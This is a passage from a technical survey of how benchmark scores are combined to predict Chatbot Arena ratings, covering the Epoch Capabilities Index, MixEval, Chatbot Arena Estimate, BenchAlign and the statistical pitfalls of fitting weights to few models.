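A 100-point lead in this Elo rating therefore adds 0.05 to the evaluation score and 0.75 points to the whole index. The judges are language models and the submissions are business documents, so these ratings may have little in common with Arena's.

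The index's weights are only as good as the judgment behind them, which concerns professional work. The index is therefore a reasonable guide for a company that wants an agent to fix its software. But nothing suggests that research physics should get a tenth of the weight when predicting which models Arena voters will prefer.

### A common scale estimated from the scores

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, sets no weights by hand in its Epoch Capabilities Index. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

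s = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is close to the Bradley-Terry formula, with a benchmark in place of the opposing model. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases.

To fix the scale, Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale GPT-4 had a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 had 2.65, so their expected WinoGrande scores are 83% and 93%. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 3, the same two models would score 6% and 61%. (The public index uses friendlier numbers, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.)

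Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible scores. A program finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimise the squared differences between expected and actual scores, with a small penalty on large values. This makes it possible to compare the capabilities of two models even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. A plain average would overrate a model tested only on easy benchmarks.

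The fit implies weights, although nobody chooses them. If a model's score on one benchmark changes slightly while the difficulties and slopes stay fixed, its estimated capability changes roughly in proportion to α × s × (1 − s), where α is the benchmark's slope and s is the model's score on it. The product s × (1 − s) is 0.25 at a score of 50% and 0.0475 at 95%, so a benchmark on which a model scores 50% counts about five times as much as an equally steep one on which it scores 95%. The weights therefore differ from model to model, and a benchmark automatically loses influence as models master it.

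The main assumption is that one number can describe a model's ability. Epoch AI justifies this with the correlations among 17 benchmarks, which had a median of 0.79 within a category and 0.68 between categories. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is, strictly speaking, false and show where it fails. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability score predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Voters asking about code and voters asking about photographs might reasonably prefer different models, a difference that a single capability score can't represent.

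Some evidence suggests that the scale captures more than the benchmarks behind it. Ho and colleagues compared it with each model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take people. They fitted a line on about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest. Capability accounted for 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks with enough data. They report no similar test for user votes and remark only that the rankings broadly match users' experience.

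Epoch AI also leaves out Elo-style results, including those of WebDev Arena, because the method needs scores between 0 and 1. As a result, agreement between the index and Arena can't be due to the index including Arena's votes.

### MixEval and the choice of questions

Ni and colleagues built their benchmark, MixEval, from the questions and answers of existing tests. They used questions people had asked on the web to choose which test questions to include.

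1. **Mining queries.** The researchers started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A language model, Vicuna 33B, picked out about 20,000 likely questions and requests from part of the archive. GPT-4 labelled these as genuine or not, and the researchers trained Vicuna on the labels. The trained version found 2 million queries in the whole archive. GPT-4 Turbo then removed the remaining errors and anything that called for images or other media.
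2. **Matching.** A program converted every query, and every question in a pool of 18 benchmarks, into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a sentence. For each query it chose the benchmark question with the most similar embedding, subject to a limit on the length of any accompanying text. A web query about why cats purr might lead to a trivia question about animals.
3. **Scoring.** Models answer the benchmark questions, which have known answers, and never see the web queries, which don't. A small language model reads each reply and checks it against the answer.

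The standard version of MixEval has 4,000 questions. The matching determines its weights: TriviaQA (general trivia) supplies 31% of the questions, MMLU 21% and DROP (questions about a passage of text) 12%. MixEval also has a harder set of 1,000 questions, MixEval-Hard, selected by favouring questions that strong models got wrong while keeping the mix of topics close to the original.

MixEval had a Spearman correlation of 0.93 with the arena rating, and MixEval-Hard had 0.96. Of the 44 chat models in the paper's results, 34 have an arena rating, so the correlations are probably based on about that many. With 34 models, the 95% intervals would be 0.86 to 0.96 for MixEval and 0.92 to 0.98 for MixEval-Hard.

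MixEval-Hard was better than MixEval at ordering the strongest models. Among the ten models with the highest Arena ratings in the paper's table, the correlation with those ratings works out at 0.92 for MixEval-Hard and 0.66 for MixEval. But those ten models covered 109 points on Arena's scale, a far wider range than the top ten of 2026.

Even a benchmark that matches Arena this closely can miss a large gap between two models. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku both scored 79.7 on MixEval and were 0.2 points apart on MixEval-Hard. Their Arena ratings were 1102 and 1178, which gives Haiku an expected win rate of 61%. Voters evidently liked something about Haiku's answers that questions with short correct answers don't measure.

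To find out where the high correlations came from, Ni and colleagues built two simpler mixtures. One took the same number of questions from every benchmark. The other took random questions from each benchmark in MixEval's proportions, so it had MixEval's weights without its selection of questions. Both correlated clearly less with Arena than MixEval did, and the mixture with MixEval's proportions was hardly better than the uniform one.

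So nearly all of the gain came from choosing particular questions within each benchmark. For each of the ten largest benchmarks, the questions that MixEval selected correlated better with Arena than the full benchmark did. Ni and colleagues suspect that the questions' difficulty matters as well as their topic, but they didn't separate the two effects. A single average score per benchmark may therefore leave out the most useful information.

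MixEval assumes that questions on web pages resemble the ones that Arena users ask, though the paper's own comparison found that Arena's prompts were more technical. The correlation of 0.96 suggests that this difference mattered little for the models of early 2024. It may matter more now that people give models long programming jobs, because trivia questions are a poor proxy for that work.

### Chatbot Arena Estimate

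Spangher, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbot Arena Estimate*, describe a composite that a mostly Google team built for quick comparisons of internal models. Unlike the other scores here, it has the explicit aim of estimating the arena rating. It arranges 14 sets of questions in a tree with three branches:

- **Factual knowledge** has six sets, among them SQuAD, BoolQ and the harder ARC questions.
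- **Social sensitivity** has six sets about race, sexuality and socio-economic status. Half of them leave out the information needed for an answer, to see whether the model falls back on a stereotype.
- **Problem solving** has two sets, college mathematics and college computer science, both from MMLU.

The program combines scores up the tree by simulation. If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, the program represents its true success rate by a beta distribution with parameters 80 and 20, a bell-like curve between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.04. The program draws a success rate from this curve and simulates a batch of right and wrong answers at that rate. It then pools the simulated answers from all the sets in a branch and forms a new beta distribution from the totals. It repeats the process to combine the three branches into one overall score.

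According to the published pseudocode, every set within a branch contributes the same number of simulated answers, and so does every branch. Apart from random noise, the overall score is therefore the mean of the three branch averages, much like LiveBench's rule. College mathematics gets a sixth of the weight and SQuAD an eighteenth, only because mathematics shares its branch with one other set and SQuAD with five. The simulation adds a margin of error for the limited number of questions, but it can't establish whether social sensitivity should make up a third of a score meant to predict votes.

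Spangher and colleagues report a Pearson correlation of 0.92 with the arena rating, against 0.77 for MMLU. They tested 14 models, but their p-values don't fit that number. The p-value of a correlation r over n models comes from

t = r × √((n − 2) / (1 − r²))

With 14 models, correlations of 0.92 and 0.77 would have p-values of about 0.000003 and 0.0013. The reported p-values are 0.0004 and 0.0033, which are about what 9 and 12 models would give. Some models may have lacked a rating or an MMLU score, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The table shows Fisher intervals for 14 models and for the smaller counts.

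| Correlation with the arena rating | r | Reported p | Models that fit p | 95% interval | Interval if n = 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena Estimate | 0.92 | 0.0004 | 9 | 0.66 to 0.98 | 0.76 to 0.97 |
| MMLU | 0.77 | 0.0033 | 12 | 0.35 to 0.93 | 0.40 to 0.92 |

The intervals overlap widely, but that alone doesn't settle which score is better, because the two scores correlate with each other (0.83). Williams's test, which accounts for this, gives a p-value for the difference of about 0.16 if the correlations being compared both come from the same 9 models, 0.08 for 12 models and 0.05 for 14. If they come from different sets of models, the comparison is weaker still. The composite may well be better than MMLU, but these results don't establish that.

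### Fitting without fitted weights

Another reason to discount the 0.92 is that Spangher and colleagues tried "a few aggregation schemes" and kept the one that correlated best with Arena. They did not fit the weights by regression, so the weights appear as independent of the Arena ratings as LiveBench's, but they used the same ratings to choose the composite and to test it.

Choosing the best-scoring of several weighting schemes after seeing the results can make its correlation with the arena rating look higher than it is. Suppose someone tries five schemes on nine models, and each scheme has a true correlation of 0.80. By a rough calculation, the best of the five would typically show a correlation of about 0.92 if their errors were independent. Real schemes combine the same scores for the same models, so their errors tend to be similar. If the correlation between those errors were 0.9, the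 best scheme would typically show about 0.85.

The true inflation for Chatbot Arena Estimate could be smaller or larger, depending on how many schemes the team tried and how much they differed. The paper doesn't report how many there were or the correlations of those the team rejected. The team had similar freedom in choosing benchmarks, picking some to represent clusters of related tests and adding others because they were well known. A developer can avoid the problem by choosing the benchmarks and the averaging rule before looking at any ratings, or can at least publish the result for every version tried.

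## Learning the weights from preference data

Spangher and colleagues tried several averaging schemes and kept the one that best matched Arena. A regression searches over every possible set of weights. It starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each subtask, or for each question, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each model also has a rating or rank from the target preference. Model i's composite score, sᵢ, is the weighted sum of its scores xᵢ₁ to xᵢₖ, and the best-fitting weights depend on how one measures the composite's distance from the target preference.

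### Fitting ratings

If the target is a rating yᵢ, such as an arena rating, the usual choice is least squares, which minimises the average squared error:

(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − b − sᵢ)²

Here n is the number of models, and b is a constant that puts the composite on the rating's scale. Let X be the table of scores and y the list of ratings, with the average subtracted from each column of X and from y. The weights are then w = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy. This formula works only if there are more models than weights and no column is a weighted sum of the others. With 30 models and 50 subtasks, infinitely many sets of weights typically reproduce the ratings perfectly, and most of them would be useless for predicting the rating of a 31st model.

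Ridge regression adds a penalty for large weights:

(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − b − sᵢ)² + λ Σ wⱼ²

The solution becomes w = (XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀy, where I is the identity matrix. It exists for any λ above zero, however many columns X has. A larger λ pulls the weights towards zero and spreads them more evenly over subtasks whose scores rise and fall together. Analysts usually choose λ by fitting on some of the models and checking which value best predicts the rest. They also rescale the columns first, because a subtask whose scores barely vary would otherwise need a large weight and incur a large penalty. *Putting HUMANS first* used ridge regression to predict user satisfaction from question scores, though with only seven models.

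In an invented example, coding scores correlate at 0.8 with the arena rating, mathematics scores correlate at 0.6 with it, and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.9 with each other. With every variable rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, the weights are as follows.

| Method | Weight on coding | Weight on mathematics | Correlation with the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1 | 1 | 0.72 |
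| Least squares | 1.37 | −0.63 | 0.85 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.1 | 0.85 | −0.15 | 0.82 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.77 |

Least squares always has the highest correlation on the models used for fitting, because that is what it optimises. Ridge regression fits those models less closely, which may improve its predictions for other models.

### Fitting an order

Squared error can be the wrong measure when people care about which model ranks higher. Suppose the two best models have ratings of 1500 and 1490 and a weak one has 1200. Swapping the top two ratings in the prediction adds 10² + 10² = 200 to the squared error. Missing the weak model's rating by 15 points adds 15² = 225, although it leaves the ranking unchanged. Minimizing squared error therefore favors reversing the top two models over missing the weak one by 15 points.

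The alternative is to fit pairs of models. Burges (2010), in *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART*, describes RankNet, a method that Microsoft researchers used for ordering web search results. For every pair in which the target puts model i above model j, it adds this loss:

log(1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

A pair adds 0.13 to the loss if model i's composite is 2 higher than model j's, 0.69 if the two are equal, and 2.13 if i's is 2 lower. As Burges explains, the total loss is a smooth approximation to the number of pairs in the wrong order, so minimising it comes close to maximising pairwise accuracy.

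No formula gives the best weights here. A program starts from random weights and improves them in small steps. For each pair, it changes the weight on column k by

step size × (xᵢₖ − xⱼₖ) / (1 + e^(sᵢ − sⱼ))

When the columns are single questions, this rule raises a question's weight if only the preferred model answered it correctly and lowers the weight if only the other model did. If both models were right or both were wrong, the pair has no effect on that weight. The changes are largest for pairs that the composite currently has in the wrong order.

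The pairwise loss uses the same curve as the Bradley-Terry model. If the data are votes, the program can use the share of votes that each model won in place of a strict order:

−p log P − (1 − p) log(1 − P)

Here p is the observed share for model i, and P is the share that the Bradley-Terry formula predicts when the composites are used as the strengths. The method suits real voters because it allows preferences to contradict each other, as when voters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

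The choice depends mostly on what the target contains. Ridge regression suits reliable ratings when the size of the gaps matters, for example when a developer wants a forecast in Arena points. Plain least squares is enough if there are many more models than weights. For a bare ranking, the pairwise loss is more natural, because a regression on ranks would treat the step from first to second as equal to the step from 100th to 101st. Vote shares are a better target than a bare ranking when the underlying votes are available, because in a ranking a one-point lead looks as certain as a 300-point lead.

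*Learning to Rank for Information Retrieval* (Liu, 2009) distinguishes pointwise methods, which fit each item's value separately, from pairwise and listwise methods. Listwise methods evaluate the whole ordering at once and can penalize mistakes near the top more heavily, whereas RankNet, a pairwise method, treats all pairs alike.

### What a negative weight means

In the example above, least squares gave mathematics a weight of −0.63, even though models with higher mathematics scores had higher ratings. With two rescaled subtasks, the weight on the second is

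w₂ = (c₂ − r × c₁) / (1 − r²)

where c₁ and c₂ are the subtasks' correlations with the rating and r is their correlation with each other. The weight is negative whenever c₂ is less than r × c₁, and here 0.6 is less than 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. In words, the models with better mathematics scores were more popular overall, but among models with the same coding score they were less popular.

The mathematics subtask's negative weight becomes positive under ridge regression with λ = 0.5, so its sign isn't a stable property of these data. Weights like this should be common because benchmark scores tend to be highly correlated. The negative weight doesn't mean that users dislike mathematics, or that a developer could win votes by making a model worse at it.

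A subtask can also have a large weight without being related to the target. Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a good prediction has to allow for the patient's age, which therefore gets a weight.

In the simplest case, from *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025), there are two columns: the signal plus a disturbance, and the disturbance alone. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the weights are 1 and −1.

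Suppose a coding benchmark's score is the sum of coding skill (the signal) and a model's familiarity with the test's answer format (the disturbance). If voters care only about coding skill, the best composite uses a second test, which measures only familiarity, to subtract familiarity from the coding score. The second test's weight depends on how it measures familiarity. If it registers familiarity at half strength, its weight is −2, twice the size of the weight on the coding score. If a higher score means less familiarity, its weight is positive. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) derives the general result and concludes that linear models are harder to interpret than people assume.

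A weight describes how to adjust the composite given all the other columns. The plain correlation between subtask scores and user preferences is a better guide to whether models that do well on a subtask are popular. A negative weight on a single question might also have a simple cause, such as a wrong answer key that the better models fail to match. When the fit uses few models, the sign may be due to chance.

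### BenchAlign

*Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (Gutierrez, Leng and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of fitted weights so far. Its method, BenchAlign, fits weights to single questions. The data come from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which recorded every answer by 4,576 open models to 21,606 questions. The questions are divided into 53 tasks and come from six benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, GPQA, MATH, BIG-Bench Hard, MuSR (reasoning about short stories) and IFEval (instructions that a program can check, such as writing a rap without certain words).

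No human ranking covers that many models, so the team used reward models, language models trained to score answers roughly as people would. A reward model scored each model's IFEval answers, and these scores gave the target ranking. To avoid using the same answers twice, the team dropped IFEval from the table, leaving 21,065 questions in 52 tasks. The team had complete data for 4,364 models and could establish the size of 3,994 of them.

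BenchAlign gives every question a weight and fits the weights with RankNet's pairwise loss. A model's score is a weighted sum, so the benchmark remains static and a new model only has to answer the questions. In the main experiment, Gutierrez and colleagues fitted the weights on the 3,852 smaller models, then ranked 142 models larger than any of these, each with at least about 70 billion parameters.

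There are more than five times as many questions as models, so in principle some set of weights could put the training models in perfect order. The method doesn't penalize large weights, so only the small steps and limited training time keep them from growing too large. The team compared step sizes on the test models, which can make a method look better than it is. But two step sizes that differed tenfold gave almost the same result, so this probably made little difference.

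### Results on larger models

BenchAlign's ranking of the 142 large models had a Spearman correlation of 0.71 with their helpfulness, as measured by a reward model called ArmoRM. The unweighted score, which is the share of all questions answered correctly, had a correlation of 0.15, and the best of the 52 tasks had 0.49. BenchAlign put 78% of pairs of models in the right order, against 54% for the unweighted score.

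A different fixed weighting would probably not have made the unweighted score a good predictor. The tinyBenchmarks baseline keeps 100 questions from each task, which gives the tasks roughly equal influence, and its correlation was 0.16.

The table shows results for the same 142 models and several targets. For the "judge" rows, four other reward models scored answers to hard precalculus problems instead of IFEval answers.

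| Target preference | Unweighted score | Best single task | BenchAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (ArmoRM) | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Helpfulness (GPT-2) | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Coherence (ArmoRM) | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| Complexity (ArmoRM) | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Verbosity (ArmoRM) | 0.10 | 0.36 | −0.04 |
| Judge 1 | −0.05 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Judge 2 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Judge 3 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
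| Judge 4 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.60 |

BenchAlign usually does better than the best single task, sometimes by a wide margin. With 142 models, Fisher's formula gives a confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.78 for the correlation of 0.71, and 0.18 to 0.47 for the correlation of 0.33. The lead on the first target is therefore unlikely to be luck, but the leads of 0.02 on the GPT-2 target and Judge 3 are too small to be meaningful. The true intervals are wider because many of these models are closely related. On verbosity, BenchAlign was no better than a random order and clearly worse than the best single task.

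The failures seem to come from the jump in size between the training and test models. Gutierrez and colleagues also held out 2%, 5% or 10% of models at random, so that the two groups had similar sizes. In these tests, BenchAlign's correlations for helpfulness and honesty ranged from 0.76 to 0.93. With the GPT-2 target they were 0.76 to 0.80, far above the 0.33 found when the test models were large, and even verbosity reached 0.59 to 0.70. The benchmark answers evidently contain information about these targets, but the relation found among small models does not hold among large ones. Part of the difference is due to the wider range of models in a random sample.

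However, performance didn't fall steadily with model size. When the team held out all models above about 30 billion parameters, BenchAlign's correlation was 0.71 for ArmoRM helpfulness and 0.39 for the GPT-2 target. When they held out all models above 13 billion, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.55.

The team compared RankNet with four methods that give some pairs more importance than others. On the 30-billion split with ArmoRM helpfulness, RankNet had the highest Spearman correlation at 0.71, LambdaRank had the lowest at 0.56, and the other three fell between 0.62 and 0.70. LambdaRank's low result isn't surprising, because it concentrates on the top of the list and Spearman correlation covers all of it. A developer who cares only about the leading models would need a comparison limited to them.

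### What the fitted weights look like

BenchAlign's weights can't easily be read as a ranking of what users value, in which writing questions would come first and obscure trivia last. In one experiment, Gutierrez and colleagues replaced the reward model with a target whose subject was known, the ranking of models by their physics scores on MMLU-Pro. They gave BenchAlign 1,679 questions from six tasks, of which only geometry was obviously connected with physics.

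IFEval was the most common source of the tenth of questions with the largest absolute weights. One of the top questions asks where a teacher in a story would look for a gradebook, and another asks for a list of 100 random names. Several geometry problems had weights near zero.

The gains came from combining tasks. Weighting the geometry questions raised their correlation with the physics ranking by only 0.01, but weighting the combined questions about sports and tracking shuffled objects raised it from about 0.15 to 0.48. This fits the account of suppressors above, in which a question is useful for what it adds to or removes from the others, whatever its topic.

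The fits were at least consistent in which questions they weighted most. In a separate experiment with one of the judges as the target, the team repeated the fit with five random seeds. The most important tenth of questions overlapped between runs by 91% on average when 5% of models were held out, and by 86% when 10% were held out. These fits used thousands of models, so they don't show how stable the weights would be with a few dozen.

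Gutierrez and colleagues allow negative weights because correct answers to some questions predict a lower rank, and requiring weights of zero or more would discard this information.

### How many models and questions it takes

To find out how much data BenchAlign needs, the team sorted the training models from smallest to largest and added them 100 at a time. At each step, BenchAlign predicted ArmoRM helpfulness for test models with more than 30 billion parameters. With fewer than 500 training models, its predictions were no better than chance. With about 1,000, they were nearly as accurate as with thousands more.

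This threshold of a thousand models applies when starting with the smallest ones. The first 300 had fewer than a billion parameters and did so badly on the benchmarks that their answers were nearly useless. With a better choice of models, fewer might be enough.

BenchAlign needed about 5,000 randomly ordered questions to reach its best results, although even 100 gave some signal. Choosing the questions carefully can reduce this number. A method called metabench discards questions that are too easy or separate models poorly, then searches for a small set that predicts the full score. The table shows BenchAlign's results on ArmoRM helpfulness using only the selected questions.

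| Questions available for weighting | Models over 13B | Models over 30B | Models over 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 21,065 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| About 5,000 from tinyBenchmarks | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| 1,500 from metabench | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.57 |

A set of 1,500 questions was as good as the full set for the 13-billion split, but not for the larger models. The smaller set may still be worthwhile for a developer who wants to test a new version every day, because it costs about 7% as much to run.

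Gutierrez and colleagues also searched for the smallest group of training models that would be enough. Ten models were enough in eight of the twelve combinations of target and size, but three combinations needed 20 and one needed 400. However, they found these groups by trying many and checking the results on the test models, which a developer with unranked models can't do.

The standard for "enough" was also loose, because a group passed if its margin of error merely overlapped with that of the full training set. For ArmoRM helpfulness on the largest models, a group with a correlation of 0.54 would have passed, even though the full set's correlation was 0.71. For the GPT-2 target, one successful group of ten models had an average size of only 0.385 billion parameters. Models that small learn so little from these benchmarks that the success looks like luck.

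Small groups of models would be useful if there were a rule for choosing the right ones in advance. Gutierrez and colleagues tested whether training works best on models from the same family as the test models, for example using Qwen models to rank other Qwen models. They compared five families with 64 models each, and the matching family gave the best result in 11 of 24 cases. They consider this little different from choosing at random.

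That judgment is slightly too harsh, because a blind choice among five families would be right about five times in 24. But Qwen was the best training family in ten cases and Llama in six, counting those in which the test models came from the other family, so chance alone would produce about eight matches. Eleven is a little better than that, but the rule still picks the wrong family more than half the time, so it isn't much use.

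Training on older generations worked better. With weights fitted on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2 models, BenchAlign's ranking of later Llama 3 and Qwen 2 releases had a correlation of 0.81 with ArmoRM helpfulness, compared with 0.60 for the unweighted score and 0.65 for the best single task. Of the experiments, this one comes closest to predicting the next release. However, the newer models are closely related to the older ones, and the leaderboard closed before the latest Qwen models could be added. The team presents the result as a guide for research and advises against relying on it in practice.

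### From reward models to voters

All of BenchAlign's preference targets come from reward models, not live votes, and a reward model's scores can differ systematically from people's preferences. *CHARM* (2025) compared five popular reward models with Arena and found that their scores generally rose with a model's Arena rating, but that they overrated particular models. Weights fitted to reward-model scores would reproduce such overrating wherever the benchmark answers predict it. The honesty target is even less directly tied to users' preferences, because the data behind it are GPT-4 ratings.

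Gutierrez and colleagues respond by varying the target. The four judges were trained on different collections of comparisons and scored mathematics answers, and BenchAlign still beat the unweighted score on all four. This shows that the method doesn't depend on one reward model or on IFEval. But the choice of target still matters a lot. BenchAlign reached 0.71 on one helpfulness target and 0.33 on the other, although both reward models are supposed to measure the same quality. These experiments don't indicate which result a ranking by Arena voters would resemble.

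Reweighting is also limited to the information in the benchmark answers. Two models that answer every question alike get the same composite score, however much users prefer one of them. In the GPT-2 result for large models, the benchmarks contain little information about the target, and the team accepts that BenchAlign is limited in such cases. They reply that benchmarks that each correlate weakly with the target can still be informative together, as the physics experiment and the random splits suggest. When the available tasks already matched the physics ranking well, reweighting made the match slightly worse.

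There is no reason to predict the rank of a model that has already been ranked. Gutierrez and colleagues see the value of prediction in ranking models that nobody has tested yet, and they mention healthcare, where rankings based on real clinical work are scarce.

But a hospital with scarce ranking data is unlikely to have 1,000 ranked models to learn from. Even the 427 models on Arena's text leaderboard would be too few, and many of those are private models whose answers to individual benchmark questions aren't public. Unless someone finds a way to choose a small training group in advance, the method will probably need more ranked models than are available where its predictions would be most useful.

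## Why weights fitted to a few models are unreliable

Gutierrez and colleagues fitted weights to thousands of ranked models, but few developers have that many. They more typically have ten or twenty models with dependable ratings, and at least as many subtasks as models. A regression on so little data can reproduce every rating exactly and still give almost no information about what users prefer.

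### An exact fit to three models

In this invented example, three models have scores on two subtasks and an arena rating.

| Model | Coding | Knowledge | Arena rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 62 | 1400 |
| B | 70 | 71 | 1440 |
| C | 80 | 82 | 1470 |

A composite with two weights and a constant has three unknowns, and the three models supply three equations. Subtracting A's equation from B's, and B's from C's, removes the constant:

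10w₁ + 9w₂ = 40

10w₁ + 11w₂ = 30

The solution is a weight of 8.5 on coding and −5 on knowledge, with a constant of 1200. The composite matches all three ratings exactly. But fitting two weights and a constant would match any three ratings, even random ones, so the match is no evidence that the weights are right.

Suppose more votes raise C's rating by 10 points, to 1480. The weights become 4 and 0. If the rating rises by another 10 points, the weights become −0.5 and 5, and coding has the negative weight.

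A new model, D, scores 75 on coding and 90 on knowledge. The original weights give it a rating of 1200 + 637.5 − 450 = 1387.5, which is lower than the ratings of the other three models, even though D beats B on both subtasks. When the weights are refitted after C's first rise of 10 points, D's predicted rating increases by 72.5 points to 1460.

The weights are unreliable because of collinearity, which means that one column is nearly a weighted sum of the others. Here the coding and knowledge scores have a correlation of 0.998. The midpoint of A and C has a coding score of 70, a knowledge score of 72 and a rating of 1435. B has the same coding score, a knowledge score one point lower and a rating 5 points higher, so the fit gives knowledge a weight of −5. That weight depends entirely on this comparison, and 5 points is well within the error of a typical arena rating.

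The predicted rating for D can also be written as a sum of the three known ratings:

6.75R_A − 13R_B + 7.25R_C

Any error in B's rating is therefore multiplied by 13. If each rating has an independent margin of ±9 points, noise in the votes alone gives D a margin of 9 × √(6.75² + 13² + 7.25²), or ±147 points.

Unstable weights affect predictions much less when the new model has the same balance of skills as the old ones. For a model that scores 75 on coding and 76.5 on knowledge, the two sets of weights predict 1455 and 1460. The prediction for D is unreliable because its knowledge score is 15 points above its coding score, and no model in the table has a gap of more than 2.

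### More subtasks than models

With a third subtask, the example would have more unknowns than equations and infinitely many exact fits. The imbalance is much greater in *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models from Natural Language Processing Benchmarks* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025), which used four models and 160 benchmark scores. The models were the 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat. Paid annotators scored their answers against GPT-3.5's. The team then fitted a regression to three of the models and used it to predict the human scores of the fourth.

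Most of the predictions were still close to the actual scores. One likely reason is that when many sets of weights fit exactly, regression software usually chooses the set with the smallest sum of squares. This spreads the weight over all the subtasks whose scores rise together, so the prediction behaves rather like an average. The four models also differ mainly in size, and on most benchmarks the larger ones do better. An average is good enough to place a 34-billion-parameter model between smaller and larger models from the same family, but this is little evidence that the weights would work for another company's model. Schaeffer and colleagues warn that the results may not generalise, and they decline to draw strong conclusions from the weights on individual benchmarks.

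The human data came from 2,104 annotators and more than 13,000 conversations. That made each model's human score more precise, but a regression across models still had only four data points, one per model, and collecting more votes would not add any.

Schaeffer and colleagues also found that the table of correlations between the 160 benchmarks and 55 human scores has only three nonzero singular values, which means roughly that three independent patterns account for the whole table. They interpreted these as three underlying dimensions of performance, but data from four models cannot produce more than three, and random numbers would have given the same result. This is because a correlation depends only on each model's difference from the average, and any three of those differences determine the fourth.

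### Chance matches

Four models can be ranked in 24 orders, so a subtask without ties that has nothing to do with user preference has a 1/24 chance of matching the target order perfectly. Among 160 independent subtasks of this kind, about seven would match it, and about seven more would have the exact reverse order, which is just as useful in a regression that allows negative weights.

Pearson correlation is no more reliable with four models. If scores are normally distributed, the correlation between two unrelated variables is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, so about eight of the 160 unrelated subtasks would have a correlation above 0.9.

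Real benchmarks aren't independent, so the number of chance matches could be well above or below these figures. Luck isn't a plausible explanation for the main result of Schaeffer and colleagues, because most of their benchmarks correlated strongly with the human scores, but it is a much better explanation for small differences between benchmarks. Their list of the best predictors includes MMLU's questions on nutrition and human aging, and four models are too few to show that these topics predict the human scores better than others do.

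Perfect matches by chance become rarer as models are added, because seven models have 5,040 possible orders and ten have about 3.6 million. But right-or-wrong questions match by chance much more easily than full subtask scores. If three of seven models answer a question correctly, there are 35 possible groups of three, so a question unrelated to popularity has a 1/35 chance of being answered correctly by exactly the three most popular models. Among 15,964 such questions, about 456 would match by chance.

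*Putting HUMANS first* had that many items, and user ratings for seven audio models. It fitted ridge weights on five models and checked whether the composite score ranked the other two correctly, repeating this for all 21 possible pairs. The table compares the fitted weights with unweighted scores on the same pairs. Results for the smaller sets of items are averaged over many repetitions.

| Items used | Pairwise accuracy, fitted weights | Pairwise accuracy, unweighted |
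|---|---|---|
| 100 random items | 75.7% | 83.0% |
| 200 random items | 80.0% | 84.6% |
| 100 selected items | 88.3% | 82.8% |
| 200 selected items | 87.8% | 85.0% |
| All 15,964 items | 85.7% | 81.0% |

Fitting made the random sets worse at every size tested. It helped with sets of 30 or more items chosen to represent the full benchmark, perhaps because those sets contained fewer uninformative items. The advantage was small, though. On the full benchmark, the fitted weights ordered 18 of the 21 pairs correctly and the unweighted score ordered 17.

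### Models from the same developer

A table of 30 models may contain much less information than 30 independent models would. Suppose the three-model example had a fourth row, a renamed copy of C with the same scores and rating. The weights would still be 8.5 and −5, and the prediction for D would be no more reliable. Different versions and sizes of a model aren't exact copies, but they often share training data, methods and a style of answering. If voters like the friendly tone of one developer's models, all of those models will tend to have higher ratings than their benchmark scores predict.

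Survey statisticians have a formula for the effective number of independent observations in grouped data:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The effective number of models is n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the number of models, m is the number from each developer, and ρ is the correlation between the errors of two models from the same developer. With 30 models, six from each of five developers, and a ρ of 0.6, the effective number is 30/(1 + 5 × 0.6), or 7.5.

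The formula is exact only for estimating an average. For a weight, the effective number depends on where the differences in subtask scores come from. Six sizes of one model can show fairly well how ratings rise with general ability. But if scores on a safety subtask differ mainly between developers, the effective number for that subtask's weight is closer to five.

Related models can also make a method look more accurate than it is. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicted missing benchmark scores and found that a model's scores were easier to predict when the training data contained at least one other model with strongly correlated scores. If an unusual new model has no such peer, the published accuracy will be too optimistic for it.

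### Stronger and differently trained models

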